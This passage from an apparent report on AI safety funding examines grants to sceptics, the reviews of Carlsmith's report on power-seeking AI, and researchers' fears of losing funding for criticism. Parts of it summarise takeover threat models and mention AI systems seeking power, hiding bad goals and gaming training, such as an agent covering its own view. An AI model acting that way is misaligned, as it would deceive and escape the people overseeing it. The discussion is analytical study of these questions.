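The funding gap between Epoch and AI Impacts opened before Grace's essay appeared. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2022, when AI Impacts received less than a fifth as much. The gap then grew, although Epoch's director had come to favour faster AI development and Grace wanted a slowdown. If Open Philanthropy had allocated money by belief, AI Impacts should have received more than Epoch.

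The research on sudden jumps is older than the essay, so it could have made grantmakers less keen to fund AI Impacts before 2022, but SFF's record makes this less likely. Tallinn is more openly alarmed about AI than most donors, and he and SFF gave AI Impacts about $1.3 million, slightly more than the roughly $1.2 million they gave Epoch. The large gap between the two organizations' funding appears only in Coefficient Giving's grants.

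AI Impacts also asked for much less than Epoch received. It sought at most $895,000 in December 2022, and four months later Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $6.9 million. Funders seldom give a group several times what it requests, so the small request explains much of the difference in 2023. But Stewart and Grace said that more money could pay for another researcher, a new internship programme and more competitive salaries, and AI Impacts may have asked only for what it thought it could get after a history of small grants.

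AI Impacts had enough applicants that a shortage of recruits doesn't seem to have limited its growth. Its finances were a bigger obstacle. It had tripled its staff without securing a full year's income, just before FTX collapsed and left many charities looking for new donors. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, had $6.3 million for three years from the start, which made it much easier to plan projects and offer lasting jobs.

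Open Philanthropy may also have thought the research less useful. AI Impacts' survey was prominent. The first version was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017 by one ranking, and in *Katja Grace*, a TIME profile, Pillay (2024) credited Grace with giving the public some sense of what AI researchers think about the future. But much of the group's other work was less directly connected to AI policy. In 2022 it reviewed the mental abilities of honeybees and studied Alexander Fleming's attempts to warn the world about antibiotic resistance, and in 2024 it published a series on why American environmentalism became so partisan. Such studies might help people think about machine intelligence or campaigns to slow AI, but Open Philanthropy probably had more immediate use for Epoch's data.

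Stewart and Grace acknowledged that their output was "generally a bit harder to measure" than that of ordinary research institutions, because much of it consisted of updates to existing pages. That would put AI Impacts at a disadvantage with any funder that compares results across groups, regardless of what it published about doom. The long delay to the 2024 survey can't have helped, although a group short of staff will also take longer to publish. Whether the money or the output declined first depends on what happened when the two-year grant ended, particularly whether AI Impacts applied for another.

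## Individual sceptics who received grants, fees or posts

Funders worried about AI have also paid individual sceptics, including an economist who doubts that AI will take off suddenly and a philosopher who put the risk of catastrophe at about one in five million. Most of the money in these cases was for work other than arguing the sceptical case, so it shows that the funders tolerated the sceptics' opinions, not that they wanted to hear them.

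### Robin Hanson's grant to study gradual AI progress

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had long argued against a "hard takeoff", in which one AI project rapidly becomes far more powerful than everyone else. In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published his debate about this with its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a book. Open Philanthropy's staff interviewed Hanson in April 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016), they discussed how complex the human brain is likely to be, how complex systems usually improve, and how much of an advantage a new innovation tends to give. If intelligence depends on many small innovations, one project is unlikely to find them all before its rivals do.

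Two months later, Open Philanthropy recommended $264,525 over three years for Hanson's research on AI. It added $12,910 in 2017, when the university raised its charge for releasing him from teaching, bringing the total to $277,435. Hanson planned to work out how society would change if human-level AI came from a steady accumulation of ordinary software tools, with no single company or government in control. He would collect models of software costs and programmer productivity in the first year, apply them to AI in the second, and write up the results in the third, perhaps as a book.

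Open Philanthropy's staff gave their reasons for the grant in *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016). They did not believe Hanson's scenario was "necessarily the most likely way" for AI to develop, but they expected his data and analysis to be useful and hoped other people would study other scenarios in the same way. They called Hanson "a particularly original thinker", although they disagreed with some of *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulated human brains. Their main worry was that they might later decide they could have foreseen that the scenario was very unlikely, for example because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software.

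Hanson's grant came closer to funding scepticism itself than most of the others did, because he built the project on the assumptions behind his doubts. But his task was to study what would follow if AI develops gradually, and he did not have to show that it will. He had made his doubts public long before the grant, so the funder knew it was supporting a sceptic.

Hanson also had tenure, and the grant supplemented his job. The budget in George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis* covers a quarter of his time in the academic year and half of his summers. It allots about $106,000 to his salary over three years and $93,000 to a research assistant's wages.

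In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson wrote that he had never before had support for his work on the future, including the years he spent on *The Age of Em*. He had written the proposal in May 2015 for the Future of Life Institute, which evidently didn't fund it, for reasons that are not public. Open Philanthropy was fairly confident that no other funder planned to pay for the project, and thought Hanson would do different research without its grant. Hanson got the money, but Open Philanthropy seems to have been his only realistic source for it. A less established sceptic in that position would have good reason to worry about offending the funder.

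Open Philanthropy planned to check whether Hanson had found an assistant, how the book was going, and whether the work seemed useful or insightful. Its grant page records additional money in 2017, but no answers to these questions and no renewal. The grant is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to risk money on a sceptic, but it does not show what the funder did when the money ran out.

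The staff's main worry has partly come true, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and Hanson's models of ordinary software may describe them badly. But so far he has been right that no single organisation would control AI development. A funder deciding today whether to renew the project could reasonably object to its assumptions about software without penalising Hanson for his views on takeoff.

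### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy also sought criticism of its own research. In 2021, its analyst Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%.

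Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to review the draft. Twelve agreed to publish their comments. They included philosophers, AI safety researchers, a professional forecaster and, anonymously, an academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it in the same form.

Open Philanthropy evidently did not choose only reviewers who would agree with Carlsmith, its analyst. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002%, given by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, given by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Seven of the twelve were below Carlsmith's 5%, five were above it, and the median was just under 3%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, gave 0.5%, partly because he then thought such powerful systems would probably arrive after 2070.

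Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* contains the instructions for reviewers and the answers from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who put the risk at 0.4%. The staff planned to show each review to Carlsmith, but reviewers could send comments they didn't want him to see to another member of staff. Garfinkel thought Carlsmith's report was much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject. He was least convinced by its use of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He also thought it might be misleading to treat alignment as a matter of giving a system the right objectives. Carlsmith replied to each point and agreed with several.

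It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy paid these reviewers. Thorstad's CV lists it among the organisations he has refereed for, alongside academic journals, which usually pay referees little or nothing. If the reviewers were paid, the fees were for their opinions, whether favourable or not. Thorstad later wrote that Open Philanthropy used to commission many academic reviews of its better-known reports, that some were unenthusiastic, and that it did not always act on them.

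Open Philanthropy paid for a second round, recommending a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review the same report. The Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX collapsed. Twenty-one superforecasters took part, an average of $11,000 each, though some of the money presumably paid for Good Judgment's own work.

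The table compares their answers with Carlsmith's original ones and Thorstad's. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 0.1% |
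| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| They go on to disempower all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive and would be harder to align, but that people would probably contain the damage. Their doubts were therefore mostly about the later premises, where a forecaster's record on short-range questions is least helpful. Their answer to the sixth premise is also partly a moral judgement about how bad an AI takeover would be.

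Thorstad's overall estimate is tiny almost entirely because of two answers, 0.1% for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% for the disempowerment of humanity. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other answers, his estimate would have been about 0.7%, some 32,000 times higher. Several reviewers objected to the method in general, because multiplying a long series of probabilities can produce a figure that is too low. People tend to avoid very high estimates for any one step, and they forget that the later premises are more likely if the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers gives about 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%.

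The superforecasters' answers to a broader question imply a higher risk, of at least 2.4%. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, and the chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, if it arrived by then, at 6%.

In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) wrote that he had moved "somewhat" but not heavily towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such distant questions, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he conceded that if higher estimates would have made him more confident in his fears, lower ones had to make him less confident, and he said the result had made him more sceptical of his own inside view.

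Open Philanthropy paid for disagreement, as it did with its essay contest that same year, and its staff again changed their minds only a little. The contract is still stronger evidence of openness than the contest in one respect, because the funder had no control over the answer. It paid forecasters with a record of accuracy to examine its own employee's work, and he publicised the results even though their estimate was lower than his.

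### David Thorstad's post at Oxford and his blog

Thorstad, who had also argued for outside judges in the contest, was a research fellow at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute from July 2020 to August 2023. The institute used mainly philosophy and economics to study how to do as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy was a major donor. Its *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* (2018) records a grant of $3.1 million over five years. In April 2020, it recommended another $3.3 million, which the institute intended to spend on more early-career fellows in philosophy or economics.

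That describes Thorstad's job exactly, so the grant very probably helped pay for it, although the funder did not name him and the institute chose its own staff. Good Ventures lists a further $3.3 million given in 2021. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2022)* (2022) and Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2023)* (2023) record another $4.8 million. The five grants total about $14.5 million, and at least the last came after Thorstad's review of Carlsmith's report was public.

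The institute hired Thorstad before he became known for doubting AI risk. His earlier work was mostly about rational inquiry and decision-making, and the post paid for research on global priorities in general. But he spent some of his time there criticizing the case for putting existential risk first, and the institute published the results. For example, his institute paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five problems with attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. In 2023 he also helped run a reading group at the institute on critiques of effective altruism.

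There is no sign that this damaged his career. He left for an assistant professorship at Vanderbilt University, remained a senior research associate of the institute, and listed its director, Hilary Greaves, as a reference on his CV. He also received money from effective altruist organisations for work unrelated to his doubts. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave $40,000 in 2022 and £20,000 in 2023 for events he organised with colleagues, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave $24,460 for a summer diversity programme.

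Thorstad still rejects the main argument in Carlsmith's report. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve many goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but its defenders mostly establish the first. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

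Defenders reply that an AI may lack such scruples because its training went wrong. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment may arise and escape detection, but argues that defenders have not shown it will be severe enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but the argument for catastrophe needs a far more serious fault. He also finds the standard examples of training failures unconvincing because they involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head so it could not see unwatered tomatoes. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone cancer to find a cure faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

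Thorstad's GPT-4o example is weaker than the rest of his case. It shows that a model can say what people want, but not that it would act on this when doing something else would earn more reward. Cohen made this point in the 2023 contest. Thorstad himself mentions that a system with bad goals would have a motive to hide them. His distinction between wanting some power and wanting total power is harder to dismiss, and it puts the burden of proof on people who predict a takeover. A funder that supports such work gets a detailed test of an argument it spends large sums on.

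In one case a funder did pay directly for Thorstad's sceptical writing. In 2023 he asked for $1,000 on Manifund, an open grantmaking platform, to cover two years of his blog's running costs. In *Reflective Altruism*, he warned possible donors that he often criticized longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) and sometimes effective altruism as a whole. He added that anyone who thought existential risk was very high might consider him "among the worst people ever born".

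Within twelve hours, Austin Chen of Manifund had given Thorstad $2,000, twice what he asked for. Chen disagreed with much of Thorstad's blog but thought it helped to keep effective altruists honest, and he praised Thorstad for responding thoughtfully to feedback. Chen later wondered whether he had been too hasty and should have given only $1,000. He clearly wanted to support criticism, but the money covered web hosting and similar expenses, not salary.

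Thorstad's experience suggests that sceptics can have trouble publishing their criticism outside effective altruism. He wrote that when leading academic journals reject his critical papers, the most common reason is that editors or referees think the views he criticizes are too weak to deserve a reply. One editor rejected his paper on power-seeking because publishing a rebuttal might make the original arguments look respectable. Philosophers who want to examine the case for AI doom in detail may therefore find more interest among people who believe it than among those who dismiss it.

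The Global Priorities Institute appears to have closed, so it can no longer offer such posts. Its website now invites readers to sign up for news of any future research that continues its mission. Its fellows had an Oxford affiliation and several years to pursue their arguments, whatever they concluded. A sceptic who wants similar freedom now has to find a post at an ordinary university or persuade a funder to support a particular project.

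### Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and the Princeton grant

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, to support Nora Belrose and researchers Belrose would hire. The money was for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. The funder lists the grant under November 2023, two months after Belrose publicly attacked several ideas popular among people who worry about AI.

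In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that governments probably could not arrange a worldwide pause in AI development that achieved its supporters' aims. Even if they could, Belrose thought the powers needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. Belrose also thought a pause would harm alignment research, because researchers would have no new systems to test their theories on, and plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy.

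In the same essay, Belrose suggested that some earlier alignment research might have done more harm than good by spreading misleading ideas. One was the analogy between AI training and human evolution, which Pope had criticized in his winning contest essay. In the comments, Belrose rejected the common objection that current alignment methods teach a model to play a nicer character without making it adopt good goals. Belrose argued that adopting a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how well training carries over to new situations, and that researchers already know something about this. Later that year, Belrose and Pope jointly argued that AI is easy to control.

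Open Philanthropy's staff may have started considering the grant before the essay appeared, but they still recommended it afterwards, and for much more than Hanson received. EleutherAI's head later said the discussions were easy and mostly about the group's recent research. The grant fits Muehlhauser's statement that Open Philanthropy funds people who reject some of its basic premises. Unlike a prize, it also paid for a salary and a team.

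But the funder was paying for interpretability research, which might reveal a model's hidden goals if advanced AI is hard to align, or help show that it is easy to align. A grantmaker who thought Belrose completely wrong about the danger could still want the results. Belrose also regarded global tyranny as an existential risk, and so disagreed with the funder more about the source of the danger than about whether the future is in danger.

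By contrast, Pope's $50,000 contest prize from Open Philanthropy (2023) paid for the doubts themselves. EleutherAI's grant was more than fifty times as large. The comparison is crude, since the prize was for a finished essay and the grant paid several people for four years, but a sceptic with a useful technical skill can evidently raise far more than one who offers only an argument.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are harder to classify. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that governments should not base their policies on the idea of a superintelligence escaping control. By July 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,045,620 for Princeton, with the stated purpose of funding a benchmark that measures how well AI agents write software. Because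 the grant was to the university and came before the essay, it does not show that Open Philanthropy supports the two researchers as critics.

The public objection to the Princeton grant was also about AI capabilities, not scepticism. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, defun (2024) complained that at least two awards from the same programme had gone to professors who were developing AI agents, and so might be making AI more capable. As with Epoch, people worried about AI were quicker to object to grants that might speed up its development than to grants for people who doubted the danger.

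## Researchers who say they feared losing money for criticism

The sceptics described so far got money from people who disagreed with them. Other researchers say colleagues warned them that they would lose funding if they criticized the donors or ideas the donors favour. The best-known case concerns a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

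### What "Democratising Risk" argued

Cremer and Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in people becoming, or giving way to, technologically enhanced beings. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. Strong longtermists think we should sometimes do what is best for the far future, even when that conflicts with the needs of people alive today.

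These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition includes any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. By that standard, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress both count as existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp thought few people would agree. They cited a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a much broader group than total utilitarians. They also feared that researchers with such values might recommend extreme measures that created new dangers. They wanted the field to study the causes of extinction separately from its ethics, learn from established methods of risk assessment, and give the public a say in its policy recommendations.

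In a footnote to the paper, Cremer and Kemp reported that Open Philanthropy had given Cremer's institute more than $14 million and that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's. In the main text, they said that the writings of Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, strongly echoed the techno-utopian approach. They were therefore criticizing the worldview of people who had helped fund their institutes.

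### The warnings and the funders' replies

Cremer (2021) wrote in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, that she and her co-author had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over a paper they wrote together. They had shown drafts to more than twenty reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and published the 28th version. Some people, often senior scholars, told them privately that criticizing central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said the same people tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending key funders. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

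The pressure came from colleagues who were guessing how funders would react. Cremer did not say that any funder had threatened the authors. The dispute was partly about whether their institutes would lose money too.

Several grantmakers responded in the comments. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said he was sorry about what had happened and invited anyone who wanted to write in-depth criticism to contact him about funding. Another grantmaker wrote that such a paper would not count against the authors or their institutes in any decision he made. Open Philanthropy replied that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and that discouraging such work could do substantial harm. The head of EA Funds said the organization was interested in paying for critiques.

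These promises have some value, because a funder who publicly made one and then punished the authors would look dishonest. But the promises came from grantmakers, not from Good Ventures, which funded most of what Open Philanthropy recommended.

Some readers who disliked the warnings also disliked the paper. A commenter called Rubi thought it asserted more than it argued and ignored the case for speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. Rubi asked what people had done to "prevent" publication, and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. Cremer defended the paper in a reply that did not answer those questions. Rubi also argued that funders may rightly stop paying someone who keeps making bad arguments. Another commenter agreed in theory but thought it hard to separate a judgement about quality from disagreement with the conclusions. Anyone investigating bias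 faces the same problem, because a rejection letter may not show whether a grantmaker turned down a critic for weak work or out of resentment.

Forum users later questioned Cremer's account, suggesting that reviewers might have objected to Émile Torres, a much harsher critic of longtermism with whom Kemp had begun an early draft. Cremer, writing as CarlaZoeC, replied that the reactions she had described came from people who didn't know about that draft. She said she and Kemp had parted from Torres mainly because they wanted a different tone and content, but also because many effective altruists had begun to discount anything with Torres's name on it. After publication, she wrote, "EAs have so far been kind towards me."

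### What happened to the authors

Neither author's later career shows a clear penalty. CERN's biographical note *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, written before the paper came out, mentions an earlier grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research in the field. It also says Cremer would start a doctorate in autumn 2021 on a scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute. Her website later described her as a doctoral student at Oxford, so she evidently started it. But the institute awarded the scholarship before the paper appeared, so it cannot show how a funder would have treated a new application.

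Kemp was still a researcher at the Cambridge centre in late 2022, when Jones and Klemperer interviewed him for the journal *Renewal*. The centre also kept some support from donors worried about AI. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a $1 million grant to the centre and says that the institute's earlier support had let it fund a five-year post for a new director. Kemp has also held a fellowship at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study. More recently, Sydney Writers' Festival's *Luke Kemp* described him as an affiliate of the Cambridge centre and the author of a bestselling book on the collapse of societies. The paper was published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024).

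It is unknown whether Cremer or Kemp asked Open Philanthropy for money after 2021. Cremer turned to neuroscience and stopped calling herself an effective altruist, and Kemp found an audience outside the field. If critics leave the field before they need another grant, nobody learns whether they would have received it.

### The warning about Bankman-Fried

In early 2023, a group of effective altruists explained in *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* why they were staying anonymous. They distinguished "shallow" critiques, which propose adjustments in the movement's own language (such as rating some programme 12% higher), from "deep" critiques, which suggest that the movement is doing something fundamentally wrong or criticize its prominent figures.

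Their main example was an essay, entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, that warned of the ethical and political risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The essay's author used a pseudonym, fearing damage to their career, and the essay won no prize. Someone else posted a comment with evidence against Bankman-Fried, but eventually deleted it after it received many downvotes. After FTX collapsed, the warning seemed much sounder than the contest result had suggested. The example shows how much a movement can lose when people hesitate to criticize a donor, although this author did publish their criticism.

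The group believed that funders meant their promises to tolerate criticism. They still did not feel safe relying on those promises, because they saw few deep critiques getting grants, had heard grantmakers dismiss scientific work because the people doing it were not "value-aligned", and knew that donors and leading scholars were often friends. A shortage of funded critiques is weak evidence of bias, since critics who expect a refusal may never apply.

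### Habryka's claim about criticizing the donor

In a footnote on lukeprog's page in November 2024, Oliver Habryka guessed that a group could lose its grant for criticizing Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz. His guess suggests that promises from staff may not be enough. He added that criticizing Open Philanthropy also made money from Good Ventures somewhat less likely, though the effect was much smaller. He called this crucial for people deciding how open to be about their opinions, but he named no group that had lost a grant this way.

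Luke Muehlhauser had already written that it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders that Open Philanthropy advised. When he replied to Habryka five days later, he said he was answering "just a few points" and did not address the claim about criticizing donors. He had warned that he would have little time for comments, so his silence does not show that he accepted the claim. But his assurances about disagreeing with Open Philanthropy did not cover what Habryka had described, which was public criticism of the man whose money it was.

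Habryka developed the argument in a podcast. TimothyTelleenLawton (2025) introduced it as "pretty one sided" in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from some fields. According to Habryka, a project's risk to the donor's reputation now had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to be recorded but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end of the episode.

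### How people can fall silent without any refusals

Suppose one donor provides 80% of an institute's income. A researcher there wants to publish a paper attacking the donor's ideas and thinks there is a 5% chance the donor would end the grant over it. The expected loss is 4% of the institute's income. The researcher's colleagues would bear most of that loss, while most of the people who benefit from the paper would work elsewhere. The institute therefore has a reason to discourage the paper even if everyone there agrees with it. If ten unconnected donors each provided 8% instead, the expected loss from offending one of them would be only 0.4%.

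The researcher has little chance of finding out whether 5% is right, because funders seldom explain refusals. If a fair funder approved 10% of proposals and a biased one approved only 5% of those from critics, a critic would be refused 90% of the time by the fair funder and 95% of the time by the biased one, so a refusal is almost no evidence of bias. An approval would be more reassuring, since it would be twice as likely from the fair funder, but researchers who keep their criticism to themselves never get that reassurance.

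Few people make AI safety grants, and many of them know each other, which increases the risk to critics. The anonymous group of 2023 reasoned that word of a critical application would spread, and the applicant might never get money from any funder in the movement. Having several funders does little to reassure applicants who believe this.

Researchers also have to guess which opinions would offend funders, who publish their priorities but not the remarks they would object to. A cautious researcher therefore avoids saying anything that might offend them. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy's staff had to make similar guesses about their donor, Moskovitz. If so, a grantee would have to guess what the staff thought would offend him.

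A funder that tolerates criticism can show this only when someone criticizes it and then applies for money. If nobody dares to do that, researchers' fear of losing money can last for years.

### How far to trust the testimony

Cremer's post is good evidence that some senior scholars feared funders, because she described what they told her and several grantmakers took the report seriously. It is weak evidence that funders would have retaliated, since the scholars may have had private knowledge or may have been repeating a rumour. Nobody can check which, because Cremer refused to name them. She wanted people to discuss incentives rather than individuals.

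The shortage of public complaints does not show that researchers feel free to criticize, because nobody can count those who kept quiet. Cremer reported that many effective altruists had thanked her privately for writing what they would not dare to write, and she would not have heard from everyone who felt that way.

The people who speak publicly may also be unrepresentative. Those with a secure income risk less by speaking, and they may underestimate how frightened a junior colleague feels. But people with a grievance have more reason to speak than people whom funders have treated well, so the public record probably overrepresents bad experiences. Only an anonymous survey of a broad sample of researchers could show how common the fear is.

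### Criticizing a donor and doubting AI doom

Most of these critics did not doubt AI doom. Cremer and Kemp called the study of global catastrophes vital and criticized the field for not considering bans on dangerous technologies. Habryka thinks AI poses a serious existential risk. The anonymous group mostly objected to how effective altruists govern themselves and distribute money.

A donor might well welcome an argument that AI is safer than it looks and still resent being called a bad influence, partly because the first critique is shallow and the second is deep. Someone who argues that the risk is 1% instead of 10% proposes a large change to a calculation the funder already makes. But to say that the donor's fortune distorts the whole field is to question whether the donor should be making the calculation at all. People who criticize donors may therefore really fear losing money, even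 though sceptics such as Robin Hanson and Nora Belrose have received grants.

Politico's anonymous source, a researcher on AI and biosecurity in Washington, asked not to be named to avoid losing funding, which shows that the fear extends beyond the effective altruist forums. This case is harder to classify because readers cannot check whether the researcher doubted AI catastrophe or had ever seen a funder punish a critic. In at least one case in that field, a funder reportedly supported skeptical research. James Smith, a commenter on LessWrong, noted that Open Philanthropy had funded research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. He was replying to a claim that the funder had bought science to support policies it already wanted.

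Direct testimony from doubters is scarce and mixed. When Muehlhauser posted his gloomy view of superintelligence, two readers commented on social pressure, but neither mentioned losing money. One said that effective altruists were under "massive social pressure" to take arguments for doom seriously, and that some who privately thought the arguments were nonsense probably hid it behind polite uncertainty. The other, who leaned towards scepticism, said they had not felt much pressure and complained mainly that people ignored the arguments.

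### Proposed remedies

Cremer wanted effective altruism to break up its large funding bodies and reduce each organisation's dependence on them. One reader pointed out that most of these bodies are private foundations, which the movement has no power to break up. Attracting new donors is more practical, but it helps only if they decide independently. If each of three funders has a 30% chance of refusing someone for being a critic, the chance that all three refuse is about 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) when they decide independently and 30% when they all follow the same adviser.

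Many funders also get money from one another. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report says Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. The fund wanted more independence, so Open Philanthropy agreed to give it two dollars for every dollar from small donors for six months, up to $3.5 million. A researcher who had offended Open Philanthropy would still have had reason to hesitate before applying to the fund.

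Another reader worried that funders who agree too closely would act like a single funder, while funders who disagree too much would pay for projects the others consider harmful. A critic replied that even like-minded funders are unlikely to reject someone just for upsetting one of them. This is convincing for personal quarrels, but less convincing when a researcher disputes a belief that all the funders hold.

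Long grants would let researchers publish several unwelcome papers before asking for more money, though the fear would return as the renewal date approached. The five-year post in Cambridge gives its holder that freedom, but it went to the director, who needed it less than the centre's junior staff. Tenure lasts longer, and it allowed Hanson to argue with the field for years without relying on its money. But young academics must first get through years of temporary jobs, when they have most to lose. Some readers worried that guaranteed support would protect bad work. Another replied that tenured professors do not seem to produce worse research than colleagues whose jobs depend on evaluation.

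The anonymous group also proposed that institutions offer known critics a year's pay to write a detailed critique, or that donors set up a "counter foundation" with independent staff to investigate the movement. MacAskill's offer in 2021 was a small step in this direction. The weakness of such schemes is that if the funder chooses which critics to pay, it can pick the ones it finds agreeable. The group therefore also wanted dissenters on the judging panels of criticism contests, much as David Thorstad had wanted outside judges for Open Philanthropy's contest.

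A lottery would leave the funder less discretion. Grantmakers would first remove the worst proposals and then draw some of the winners at random. Critics who passed the first stage would have the same chance in the draw as everyone else, even if they had annoyed the donor. But the funder would support some projects it thought weaker than others it had turned down, which is a serious drawback if it believes that good grants could prevent a catastrophe.

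Cremer tried to get some of these ideas tested. She sent MacAskill a list of reforms and, after they met, suggested ways to collect data and try out decentralised funding. According to Cremer, he was busy but promised to pass her message to his team, and nobody contacted her again. FTX's charitable arm, which had already let other people give away some of its money, was interested in several projects she cared about, but then it collapsed.

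## Groups refused money for being too alarmed or too political

AI safety funders have also turned away groups that fear AI as much as they do, or more. Funders must have had reasons other than doubt about AI doom for these refusals, and the same reasons may explain why they refused some doubters. They may dislike lobbying, for example, or worry about their donors' reputations.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

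The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for money on the Effective Altruism Forum, warning that the group would otherwise close in 30 days. By June it could no longer pay its staff and had stopped operating. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and Macroscopic Ventures had all turned it down. Those five gave about 95% of the 2025 money counted in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, so CAIP had few other funders to ask.

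Green-Lowe published several of the replies. Open Philanthropy's staff admired CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". They thought its lobbying record was better than they had first believed, but still not strong enough. They also set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) organisations because few donors will fund them. These American nonprofits may lobby freely, but their donors get no tax deduction. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that Longview's donors could not fund every promising project in AI policy. Macroscopic Ventures gave no reason.

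None of these funders complained that CAIP was too alarmed. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had nearly the opposite worry, that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that deceives and kills everyone, and might give up its honesty to gain political influence. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about existential risk, but the manager did not respond to them. Another manager at the fund, who had worked at CAIP, thought political advocacy in general was unpromising.

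Green-Lowe's main complaint was about how funders judged applications. Green-Lowe had previously spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services. Those competitions used written rubrics to award points for measurable results, such as up to three points for a rehousing programme that got its clients health insurance. AI safety funders had nothing comparable. Open Philanthropy published six considerations, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, but it weighed them "holistically" and gave CAIP no scores. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund score applications from −5 to +5 without a rubric that explains what earns a point. One grantmaker defended the lack of targets, saying that groups would chase them, for example by arranging pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings.

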